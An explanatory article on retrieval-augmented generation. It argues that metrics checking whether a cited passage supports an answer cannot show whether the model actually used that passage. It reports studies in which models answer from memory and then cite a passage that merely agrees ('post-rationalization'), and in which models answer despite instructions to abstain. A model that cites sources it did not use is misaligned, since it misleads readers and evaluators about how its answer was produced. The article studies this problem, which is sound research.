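# Why a passage that supports a language model's answer may not be where the answer came from

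## How retrieved passages and model memory both feed an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a document collection along with a question, so that it can use them to answer. Companies use it in search, customer support and medical question answering. Without retrieved passages, a model can use only the information stored in its weights during training, which may be stale or wrong. A document collection is easy to update, and readers can check the answer against the passage. Evaluators commonly test a RAG system by asking whether the passage supports the answer, meaning that a reader of the passage would accept that the answer follows from it. This test doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer, because the fact may well have been in its weights already.

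### From question to cited answer

Suppose a user asks when Finland joined the European Union. The system has a collection of documents, which its builders have cut into short passages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

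A component called the retriever then looks for the passages that best fit the question. Lewis and colleagues used one neural network to turn each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and another to do the same for the question. They then took the passages whose vectors had the largest dot product with the question's. Simpler retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, score passages by the words they share with the question. The retriever passes on only a handful of passages. Suppose the top passage for the Finland question reads: "Finland, Sweden and Austria became members of the European Union on 1 January 1995."

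Next, the system puts the passages, usually numbered, into the model's input (the prompt), along with the question and some instructions. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) includes an example. The prompt starts with an instruction to extract the answer from one of the documents, or to respond "NO-RES" if none of them contains it. Three numbered passages about Batman films and cartoons follow, then the question (who played the Penguin in the television series?) and the word "Answer:".

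The model continues that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the preceding text to compute a probability for every possible next token. It usually generates citation markers the same way. If the instructions ask for sources in brackets, the model can write "[1]" after "1995" without a separate mechanism recording which passage it drew on. Some systems instead search for a matching source only after the answer is complete.

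In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested a set-up in which the model first either requests a search or answers directly. After a search, the instructions require it to answer from the retrieved passages alone or to abstain.

Lewis and colleagues wrote their procedure as a single probability. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer, one of their two versions comes to

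p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top passages. The factor p_η(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage, and p_θ(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes the answer given the question and that passage. The symbol θ stands for the trained weights of the answering model, and it is there in every term. Lewis and colleagues called these weights the "parametric memory" and the document index the "non-parametric memory". Nothing in the formula makes the probability of "1995" depend much on z. If the weights already make "1995" a very likely continuation of the Finland question, that probability can stay high even when z is a passage about Finnish lakes.

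### What the weights already hold

Facts enter the weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, illustrated this with T5, a model that learned by filling gaps in web documents. One such document might give January 1882 as the birth date of Franklin D. Roosevelt. Asked later when Roosevelt was born, with no document in its input, the model can produce the date. Roberts and colleagues called the task "closed-book question answering", after the exam for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand; a system with retrieval sits an open-book exam. A closed-book answer, then, is one that a model gives with no passage in its input, and model memory is whatever it can state from its weights alone. (Papers mostly write "parametric memory" or "parametric knowledge".)

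Even in 2020, closed-book models, which answer without retrieving passages, scored not far below retrieval systems. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the best model that Roberts and colleagues trained, with about 11 billion parameters, scored 35.2%, compared with 41.5% for the strongest retrieval system in their comparison.

Models have since become much better at recalling facts from memory. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 hard factual questions to be answered without search tools, including one about the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also tests recall without documents or tools, using questions filtered to remain difficult for leading models. On the current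 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Most of the questions in these tests are much harder than the question of which year Finland joined the EU.

Closed-book results depend on how the question is asked. The research group Epoch AI runs the same 1,000 questions independently and reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them when given no further instruction. Epoch AI then added a short text telling models to give their single best guess, and the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1% across the models it re-tested. The weights had not changed, so a model's refusal to answer closed-book is poor evidence that its weights lack the fact.

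### Two sources in one answer

Retrieved passages affect what a model writes. Lewis and colleagues showed this by swapping a system's document collection while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They asked it who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the leaders and the Wikipedia came from different years, accuracy dropped to 12% for one mismatch and 4% for the other, so for questions like these, the answer mostly depended on the documents.

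But the same system also got 11.8% of Natural Questions right in cases where none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. Some of that may be inference, since a passage can give clues to an answer without stating it, but memory is the likelier source for much of it. Cuconasu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, even though their prompt required "NO-RES" whenever the documents lacked the answer. With a single document that lacked it, the chat-tuned version of Llama 2 wrote "NO-RES" only about 30% of the time. The versions without such tuning wrote it even less often, and frequently gave the correct answer anyway. The researchers called this "recall from parametric memory". At least in models of this size, an instruction to answer only from the documents does not stop the model from using its memory.

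Retrieved passages and model memory can also both contribute to the same short phrase. Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue for the answer "Hemingway" using five retrieved documents, and tracked how strongly each document was associated with each word. One document stood out at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*. After the title's first token, the associations levelled off across the documents, which suggests it no longer mattered which one the model had. To check, they gave "The Sun" to BART, the same kind of language model without retrieval, and it completed the title. So a passage probably steered the system to that book, while the model's weights supplied the rest of the title.

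### The same documents on both sides

Retrieval collections usually include material that the model was also trained on, which makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from a retrieved passage or from the model's memory. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), most people assume that every large language model learned in significant part from Wikipedia, the standard collection in this research. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can confirm this, because the developers do not publish the training data.

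Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could measure the overlap directly in *NanoKnow* because they studied nanochat, a family of small models whose main training corpus is public. They searched the corpus's 97 million web documents for answers to two standard question sets. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents, kept those that contained the answer string, and had another language model judge whether the surrounding text answered the question or only happened to contain the words. By this count, the corpus contained answers to 66.2% of their Natural Questions sample and 70.9% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia passages. When given no passage, a nanochat model answered only about 1% of the remaining questions correctly, which suggests that the sorting worked.

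However, a model doesn't always recall facts that appear in its training data. Gu and colleagues tested a nanochat model with 2.2 billion parameters on the Natural Questions that its training corpus answers. It got 28% right closed-book and 53% when the prompt included a passage from the training data. In all but the smallest models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for facts that appeared in more than fifty of the retrieved documents as for facts that appeared in one to five. Recall also varies widely among large commercial models. On closed-book questions that Cheng and colleagues wrote, all with answers in Wikipedia, accuracy ranged from 15.8% for Grok 4 Fast to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

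Gu and colleagues also tested models on open-book answers. They gave the models SQuAD questions together with the original passage, which contains the answer, and compared questions that could also be answered from the training data with questions that could not. The 2.2-billion-parameter model matched a reference answer exactly on 72% of the first group and 61% of the second. When another language model graded the answers more leniently, the figures were 78% and 74%. Gu and colleagues take the difference to mean that memory complements the passage even when the passage is sufficient. That may be right, but the questions were not divided at random, and facts repeated on many web pages may also be easier to pick out of a paragraph.

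Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document was also in the training data, a model can produce text that fits the document without relying on it, and the output looks the same either way. They add that training on a document makes recall possible but does not prove it, since the model may have used the copy in the prompt. Keeping a document out of training does not rule out recall either, because other training text may have stated the same fact.

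### Entailment, and what it leaves open

The usual automatic way to compare a passage with an answer is based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The Finland passage entails "Finland joined the European Union in 1995" and contradicts "Finland joined the European Union in 2004". It is neutral towards "Finnish voters approved EU membership in a 1994 referendum", which is true but can't be inferred from the passage. FEVER, a fact-checking test that Lewis and colleagues used, sorts claims in much the same way, by whether Wikipedia supports them, refutes them or contains too little to decide. An NLI judgment depends only on the passage and the claim, so it is the same whoever or whatever wrote the claim.

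Suppose two models receive the Finland prompt. Model A has the accession year in its weights and Model B does not, so when asked closed-book, A answers correctly and B can only guess or decline. With the passage in the prompt, both write "1995 [1]".

Researchers have built models similar to Model B. Cohen and colleagues trained small models on text after a program replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as "PERSON184". For each one, they trained a matching model on the original text. Because the placeholders changed from document to document, the models trained on masked text had little chance to attach facts to names, and their closed-book accuracy stayed close to chance. But after further training on each task, and with the names in the prompt masked in the same way, one of them answered 53.8% of SQuAD questions from the supplied passage, compared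 with 47.7% for its matching model. In the Finland passage, the three countries would become placeholders and the date would remain, which is enough to find the year.

The passage entails "1995" for both A and B. An NLI model would give both answers the same score because it would be comparing the same claim with the same passage, so we can't use that score to distinguish where each model got the year.

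## What a support check measures

Two careful readers can disagree about whether a passage supports a claim, so evaluators need a rule that different people will apply the same way. Many follow Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021).

### The "according to" test

Suppose a system writes a claim s and supplies a passage P with it. Under AIS, s is attributable to P if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". In the formal definition, a "generic hearer" must affirm the sentence "with a chosen level of confidence", so evaluators can decide how sure the reader has to be.

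The test only works for a claim that makes sense by itself. Rashkin and colleagues call this a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, but "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because it's unclear which point in his life it refers to.

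The main example is the claim that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage, from Wikipedia, gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can do the subtraction and would accept the "according to" sentence, so support includes simple inference. It is less clear how much background knowledge a reader may use. In a harder example, the passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

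In a conversation, a system might answer "he was 25 years old". The rule then applies to a paraphrase that spells out what the sentence means in context, here the full claim about Harrison and the album. Raters don't have to write the paraphrase down. They first see the answer and the conversation without the source, and say whether they can understand all of the answer. They then see the source and say whether it fully supports all of the information in the answer. Five people rated each example, and the majority decided. On this second question, pairs of raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time across four datasets. They agreed less often with two of the researchers, who rated a small sample and were stricter. On question answering, most of those disagreements arose because the passage and the answer named someone differently, for example by surname only.

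By design, AIS does not measure whether the claim is true. If the Finland passage wrongly gave 1996 as the year of accession, the answer "1996" would pass and "1995" would fail.

A support check also doesn't show where the claim came from. Rashkin and colleagues introduce attribution as "the accurate use of source documents to support generated text", but their definition doesn't require the system to have used the document. It requires the system to supply P along with s, and the reader to accept the "according to" sentence. To check the measure, they had raters judge answers from two small T5 models that received the conversation but not the document. Of the answers they could interpret, raters marked 25% and 22% as attributable to the document, though it can't have contributed to any of them. The figures for matching models that had received the document were 88% and 87%.

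### From raters to automatic scorers

Human rating is slow. Even after practice, each of the five raters needed over a minute for an average question-answering example and more than four minutes for a summary. Researchers have therefore turned to NLI models, which can make the same kind of judgment in bulk.

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, studied an automatic stand-in for AIS called AutoAIS. It is a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on NLI and related data. The passage goes in as the premise, and the question and answer together form the hypothesis. The model then gives a probability that the first entails the second:

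AutoAIS = 1 if p(entailment | passage, question + answer) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

A system's overall score is the share of its answers that receive a 1.

Longer answers may cite several passages. For these, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE, which also relies on an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Write φ(C, s) = 1 if the model finds that the passages C, joined together, entail the sentence s, and 0 if it doesn't. For a sentence s that cites the passages C,

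citation recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The score for an answer is the average over its sentences. Citation precision is meant to catch padding. A single citation c counts as irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the others can do so without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 for precision if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Suppose a sentence on Finland's accession cites both the accession passage and a passage about Finnish lakes. Recall is 1 because the two passages together entail the sentence. The accession passage scores 1 for precision and the lakes passage scores 0, so the average precision is 1/2.

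The precision rule can be too strict for a passage that supports part of a sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes scoring citations claim by claim, describes a case where one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it. ALCE counts the second citation as redundant, though a reader might find it reasonable.

Another approach is to break the answer into claims and count them. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, did this with two prompts to a language model. The first gives the model the question and the answer, and asks it to turn each sentence into one or more short statements. The second gives it the retrieved passages and the statements, and asks for a yes or no on whether the passages support each one. The resulting score is

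F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number with a yes. Es and colleagues call this "faithfulness", by which they mean support. DeepEval, another open-source evaluation package, has a metric of the same name that also divides one count of claims by another, but it counts every claim that "does not contradict any facts" in the retrieved passages.

Some models are trained specifically to check support. The one in *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4 on the paper's benchmark at a four-hundredth of the cost. It takes a document and a sentence and returns a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as "supported". If there are several documents, only one needs to support the sentence.

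MiniCheck's training data show how little a support checker's verdict depends on where a claim came from. One of the two methods used to build the data cuts a human-written document into three chunks and has GPT-4 write a one-sentence summary of each. It then also pairs each summary with the other two chunks. If GPT-4 finds that one of these chunks entails the summary, the pair goes into the training set as "supported". This is the right label for a support checker, because information often appears more than once in a document. But the model therefore learns to give a positive verdict whether or not the claim was written from that text.

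### One answer, several scores

A slightly longer answer to the Finland question might be, "Finland joined the European Union on 1 January 1995, together with Sweden and Austria [1]. Finnish voters had approved membership in a 1994 referendum [1]." Passage [1], the same one as before, gives only the three countries' accession date.

The answer contains three claims: that Finland joined on that date, that Sweden and Austria joined with it, and that Finnish voters approved membership in 1994. The passage supports the first two. The third is true, but the passage doesn't mention it. A Ragas-style score is therefore 2/3, or about 0.67. If the model that extracts the claims had treated the first sentence as one claim, the score would have been 1/2. The table shows the result for each measure, assuming the scorer makes no mistakes.

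| Measure | Input | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS (Rashkin and colleagues) | Question, answer, passage | Whether the passage supports everything in the answer | 0 |
| AutoAIS (Bohnet and colleagues) | Question, answer, passage | Whether the passage entails the answer | 0 |
| Citation recall (Gao and colleagues) | Each sentence, its cited passages | Share of sentences that the passages entail | 1/2 |
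| Faithfulness (Es and colleagues) | Question, answer, passages | Share of claims that the passages support | 2/3 |
| MiniCheck | Each sentence, document | Whether the document supports the sentence | 1 and 0 |
| Faithfulness (DeepEval) | Answer, passages | Share of claims that the passages don't contradict | 3/3 |

The same answer can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which unit is counted and how the check treats claims that the passage doesn't mention.

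Like a plain NLI judgment, all of these measures use only the text of the claim, the passage and, in some cases, the question. None uses the model's weights, the probabilities it assigned to its words, its closed-book answer, or any record of whether the passage was in the prompt.

Gao and colleagues applied their support check to closed-book answers, which ChatGPT wrote without being given any passages. ChatGPT answered questions from a set called ASQA, and the researchers then searched for the best-matching passage for each sentence and added it as a citation. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT was given five passages before answering. The check worked the same way on both sets of answers, and more than a quarter of the closed-book sentences passed. The benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled also includes both kinds of case, since models wrote from documents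 they were given in some of its ten datasets, while in others someone looked for documents after the text was written.

### How well the scorers detect support

A support score can also be wrong about whether a passage supports an answer. Bohnet and colleagues compared AutoAIS with human AIS ratings on 1,000 questions for a range of question-answering systems. Across systems, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation between AIS and exact match, the usual test of whether an answer is the same as a reference answer, was only 0.45. But for individual answers within one system, agreement between AutoAIS and the raters was "much lower and more variable", and the researchers advised against reading much into a single verdict.

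Both results can hold at once because errors on single answers may cancel out in an average. If a scorer wrongly passes 10 answers out of 100 and wrongly fails another 10, the system's overall score is right even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. A high correlation between automatic and human scores doesn't guarantee that the scores match, either. One system scored 66.3% on AutoAIS and 65.5% with human raters, but another scored 41.9% and 48.6%.

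For ALCE, Gao and colleagues measured how well automatic verdicts agreed with human labels on individual judgments. If the human labels are taken as correct, the automatic verdict was right 85% of the time for citation recall and 78% for citation precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision.

Scores also become less reliable once a system uses them to choose what to show. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each ASQA question and kept the one with the best citation recall. This raised the automatic score from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the score from human raters rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. When Bohnet and colleagues used AutoAIS to pick passages, human ratings of support also rose, but they were lower than the general relation between AutoAIS scores and human ratings would predict.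 Selection improved support in both studies, but it also favoured answers and passages whose automatic scores were too high.

A scorer that works well on one kind of data may not work well on another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers against human labels of whether a passage supports a claim. They reported AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one; guessing gives 0.5. One standard NLI model was the best of the eight on short answers from Bohnet and colleagues' AttributedQA data, at 0.90, but fell to 0.53 on LFQA, a set of long-form answers. BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are in meaning, reached 0.69 on AttributedQA and 0.91 on LFQA. Even a simple count of shared words reached 0.80 on LFQA.

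The cause is uncertain. Doubling the amount of text the NLI model could read did not help. Long answers can't be the whole explanation, because the model was again the best scorer on HAGRID, another long-form set, at 0.80. HAGRID's evidence is short quotes, while LFQA's passages run to about 320 words, so long evidence may be part of the problem. MiniCheck was steadier, scoring 0.88 on AttributedQA and 0.85 on LFQA, but none of the eight scorers got above 0.62 on ExpertQA.

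Large language models did better as judges. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets, but it cost about a hundred times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items independently. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). So when two language-model judges agree about support, they may be making the same mistakes.

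The choice of judge can affect whether one system looks better than another. In a pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. A judge model then decided, for each part, whether the answer kept to the material. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, one model scored 10 percentage points higher than the other. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same responses, the difference disappeared.

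Some of the most encouraging figures come from easy tests. Es and colleagues found that Ragas agreed with human annotators in 95% of comparisons between two answers. Their test used 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after ChatGPT's training cut-off. In each comparison, ChatGPT had written one answer with the page in its prompt and the other without. It could hardly have recalled these events, so many of the answers written without the page were probably vague or wrong, and easy to tell apart from the others. The 95% figure is little evidence of how Ragas would do on the harder case, where the model already has the answer in its memory and both answers may agree with the page.

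### A near-perfect score with no passage

DeepEval counts a claim as faithful unless the passages contradict it, so answers written without passages can score higher than answers written with them. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with each of five retrieval methods and again with no passages. The answers scored 0.978 for DeepEval's faithfulness without retrieval, compared with 0.893 to 0.902 with it.

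Bal and Puhan explain the high faithfulness score of the closed-book answers as an artefact of the metric. Nearly every claim passed because there was nothing in the context to contradict. A separate score for how well the answers addressed the question fell from about 0.7 to 0.29, so the closed-book answers were not better overall. However, their methods section describes faithfulness as "whether every claim in the generated answer is supported by the provided context". On that reading, an answer with no context has no supported claims and should score 0.

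The two readings also give different results when passages are present, though the difference is less visible. The referendum claim in the Finland answer fails a support test but passes a contradiction test. A model could add any number of facts from memory without lowering its DeepEval score, as long as the passages don't contradict them.

A strict support rule can penalize answers that have no unsupported claims. Mohammadi ran Ragas on 20 responses from the pilot study, and it scored every one below 1, including five that Mohammadi had found free of unsupported claims. Ragas had counted advice, sums based on figures in the material, and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The passages don't state any of these things, but a system that should report when its documents lack the answer would lose points for doing so.

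### How the documentation describes the scores

Users of these tools will probably learn what a score means from the documentation. DeepEval's own page explicitly describes its faithfulness metric in terms of contradiction. Confident AI, the company that develops DeepEval, describes the metric differently on its evaluation platform, where a language model checks "how many claims are supported by the retrieved context". Users can choose to penalise ambiguous claims, so their settings partly determine how claims that the context doesn't settle are scored. Even within one company's products, a "faithfulness" score may therefore mean either that the context supports the claims or only that it doesn't contradict them.

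The current page on Ragas' *Faithfulness* metric describes faithfulness only in terms of support. A response is faithful if the retrieved context can support all its claims, and the metric checks whether each claim "can be inferred" from that context. Like AIS, it measures a relation between two texts.

Other pages begin by describing support and then make claims about where the answer came from. Arize, which makes the monitoring tool Phoenix, presents its faithfulness evaluator as a way to detect information that is "not supported by or contradicts the reference context", then recommends it to users who want to "ensure answers are based on retrieved documents or search results". Comparing an answer with the documents can detect unsupported or contradictory information, but it can't establish that the answer was based on them, because that depends on how the model produced it.

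Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* defines faithfulness as the degree to which the retrieved context supports the answer. It then describes an unfaithful answer as one that "mixes in claims from the model's parametric knowledge" or invents details. But whether the context supports a claim is a separate question from where the model got it. If the model recalls the year 1995 from training and the passage also gives that year, the claim passes a support check. A claim drawn from the passage can also fail, for example when the model misreads 1995 as 1996.

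*Faithfulness Evaluator*, part of the Strands Agents toolkit for building AI agents, lists as a feature that it "checks if responses are based on conversation history". "Based on" can mean either that a response agrees with the history or that the model used the history to write it, so a reader could easily take a high score to mean that the model used it.

Researchers' vocabulary has the same ambiguity. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) trained small models for what they call context attribution. They define the task as taking a question, a finished answer and a context, and picking out the sentences that fully support the answer, though the name suggests tracing the answer back to the text that produced it. In their user study, people verified answers faster and more accurately when shown these sentences.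 For that purpose, it doesn't matter which sentences the answering model relied on.

The difference between supporting an answer and being its source matters when someone wants to know how a system works. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines faithfulness in the usual way, as the fraction of claims that are supported, and lists it as a metric that addresses "Explainability and Transparency". But the fraction doesn't show how a system arrived at its answer.

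## What it means for an answer to depend on a passage

A model used a passage if the passage helped cause the model to produce the claim. The usual way to make this precise is to ask what the model would have written if the passage had been absent or had said something else. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) says that support checks answer "Could this source support the claim?" but leave open "Did this source cause the claim?"

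### Removing the passage and changing it

Given the accession passage, Models A and B both wrote "1995 [1]", though only A had the year in its weights. Suppose we run each model twice more, once after deleting the passage and once after changing its date to 1996. When the passage contradicts A's weights, A could answer from either, so it has two rows in the table.

| Model | Original passage | No passage | Passage says 1996 |
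|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it follows the passage | 1995 | 1995 | 1996 |
| A, if it keeps to its memory | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 |
| B | 1995 | A guess, or no answer | 1996 |

B depends on the passage whether we test it by deleting the passage or by changing the date in it. Deleting the passage never changes the year A writes, which shows only that A can produce that year without it. Changing the date shows whether the year A writes depends on what the passage says.

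Real models often behave like the first row. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Their 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but after the edit it reported the false value for 191 of them. These answers depended on the passages, even though deleting the passages would have made little difference to them. Abbas and colleagues explain that deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, while an edit makes the model choose between two answers.

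Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, argue that a model should behave like the first row. If it can answer a question without a passage, it should give the same answer when shown an irrelevant one, but switch when a relevant passage contradicts it. They argue that the passage should take priority over the weights because the world changes. That is a sensible design goal, but in our example, a model that kept to 1995 would be right about Finland.

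Dependence can also be a matter of degree, which the written answer may hide. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure it with the model's probabilities. With R for the response, C for the context and Q for the question, they compute

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the chosen sources, Q)

Suppose Model A gives "1995" a probability of 0.98 with the passage and 0.90 without it, while Model B gives it 0.98 and 0.05. Removing the passage lowers the natural log of the probability by about 0.09 for A and 2.98 for B. The small drop for A is still compatible with either of its rows in the table, because this measure also relies on deleting the passage.

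### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Researchers use "attribution" both for finding sources that back up an output and for finding the training data that led to it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the first kind corroborative and the second contributive, and defined each, in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

Corroborative attribution concerns agreement in content. Let z be a piece of an output, read together with its question, and let s be a source. A corroborative evaluator is a function

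v_corr(z, s) = 1 if s corroborates z, and 0 otherwise

"Corroborates" can mean that the source states the claim in the same words, states it in other words, or entails it. Support checks based on entailment measure corroboration, and they give the same result whichever model wrote the output.

Contributive attribution concerns what changed the output. A contributive evaluator gives a score between 0 and 1 for how important s was to a particular model M when it produced z. The comparison is with a version of M trained on the same data minus s. One way to score the difference is by the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the original output. Another is to look at what the retrained model writes. If y′ is its output, then

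v_cont(z, s) = 1 if y′ does not corroborate z, and 0 otherwise

This formula includes a support check, but the check compares two answers with each other, so it can help establish a causal claim. In the paper's example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document from training would change the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed. If removing it would only change the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because both answers give the same diameter.

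As written, the formal definition covers only training documents. For passages in the prompt, an appendix suggests comparing the model's output with what it would have been if the prompt had not included the source. An evaluator only has to run the model again to do this, whereas retraining a large model without one document is rarely practical. But the weights don't change, so the model keeps whatever it learned in training.

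This distinction matters when the same document is in both the training data and the prompt. Suppose A's training data included an article on Finland and the retriever returns the same article. Training on the article may have contributed to the answer "1995" while the copy in the prompt made no difference. The training comparison and the prompt comparison would then give opposite results, and both would be correct. Calling the article "the source of the answer" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which copy they mean.

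A passage can also contribute to a claim without supporting it. Suppose a model misreads the accession passage and writes that Norway joined along with Finland. A search for corroborating text would find nothing, but a contributive method could identify the sentence the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite this kind of case as a reason to want contributive attribution, since a person could use the sentence to correct the mistake.

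### Conditions for a faithful citation

A citation brings the two relations together, because readers tend to take it as a sign of both. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation of document a for statement s faithful if it meets three conditions:

- a is among the documents that the system retrieved as context for the model;
- a supports s;
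- a had a causal effect on s.

Citation correctness requires only the support condition, so it is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The retrieval condition rules out a source that the system found only after the model finished writing, since that source was never in the model's input.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. Document 1 says that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If a model takes its answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from memory and then cites document 1 because it supports the answer, the output is identical and the citation is still correct, but it is unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization. If the model cites document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is neither correct nor faithful.

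Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is abstract, and that it is hard to find a single test that would be sufficient. They therefore propose two conditions that any faithful citation should meet and that researchers can test:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write a different statement or reach the statement another way, for example from other evidence or from memory.
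- Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

### Must the answer change when the passage does?

Under the condition about altered documents, an answer that came from a passage need not change when that passage is altered. Suppose the prompt contains two passages, [1] and [2], that both say Finland joined the EU in 1995, and the model took the year from [1]. If we change the date in [1] to 1996, the model may take the year from [2] or from its memory and still write 1995. Its original citation of [1] was still faithful, because it took the year from [1] when it wrote that answer.

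This allowance is reasonable, but it makes the condition hard to test. The answer would also stay the same if the model had never used [1], so we can't tell from the year alone whether the model used it.

The citation offers a little more evidence. Wallat and colleagues say that a faithful model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. So after the change to [1], "1995 [2]" or an uncited "1995" could be faithful, while "1995 [1]" would be an error. But that error occurs in the second run, so it counts against the original citation only if the model places citations the same way in both runs.

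Abbas and colleagues ruled out one of these possibilities by changing the value in every retrieved passage, including the titles, so that no other passage still gave the original. They counted an answer as coming from memory if it repeated the original value. This rule is stricter than that of Wallat and colleagues, who allow a switch to memory. Abbas and colleagues concede that a model might use a passage and still give the original value after the passage is edited.

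Some answers fall between the two outcomes. In about a quarter of the records for a 14-billion-parameter model, the answer reported the value in the passage but also included the original value and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these as following the passage. Three annotators judged a sample of 120 answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict differed from the label on 20, and 15 of those were answers that followed the passage but included an objection, which the annotators attributed to memory. The passage clearly affected what the model wrote in these answers, so part of the disagreement is about what should count as using the passage.

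### Content, wording and citation marker

So far, "the answer" has mostly meant the year. A passage can affect a claim's content, its wording, or the marker that follows it, and it may affect one without affecting the others.

Without a passage, Model A might write "Finland joined the EU in 1995." With the passage, it might write "Finland became a member of the European Union on 1 January 1995 [1]." The passage has changed the phrasing and perhaps supplied the day and month, but A may have taken the year from memory. Whether A used the passage is therefore a question about a particular claim, or even a particular detail, because a yes or no for the whole sentence would be misleading.

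Measures of use differ in how they treat wording. The output comparison in the moon example is unaffected by a change of units. A drop in the probability of the original response also reflects any change in phrasing, so it may be large even when the model would have stated the same fact without the passage. Abbas and colleagues note that a sentence-level figure averages over roughly a dozen tokens, only one of which carries the disputed value, so they also measured at that token alone.

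A citation marker can change while the claim stays the same. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage [1], which is about Ledger. They then copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage [4], a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited [4]. Passage [1] was still in the prompt and nothing else had changed, so the four added words caused the marker to change.

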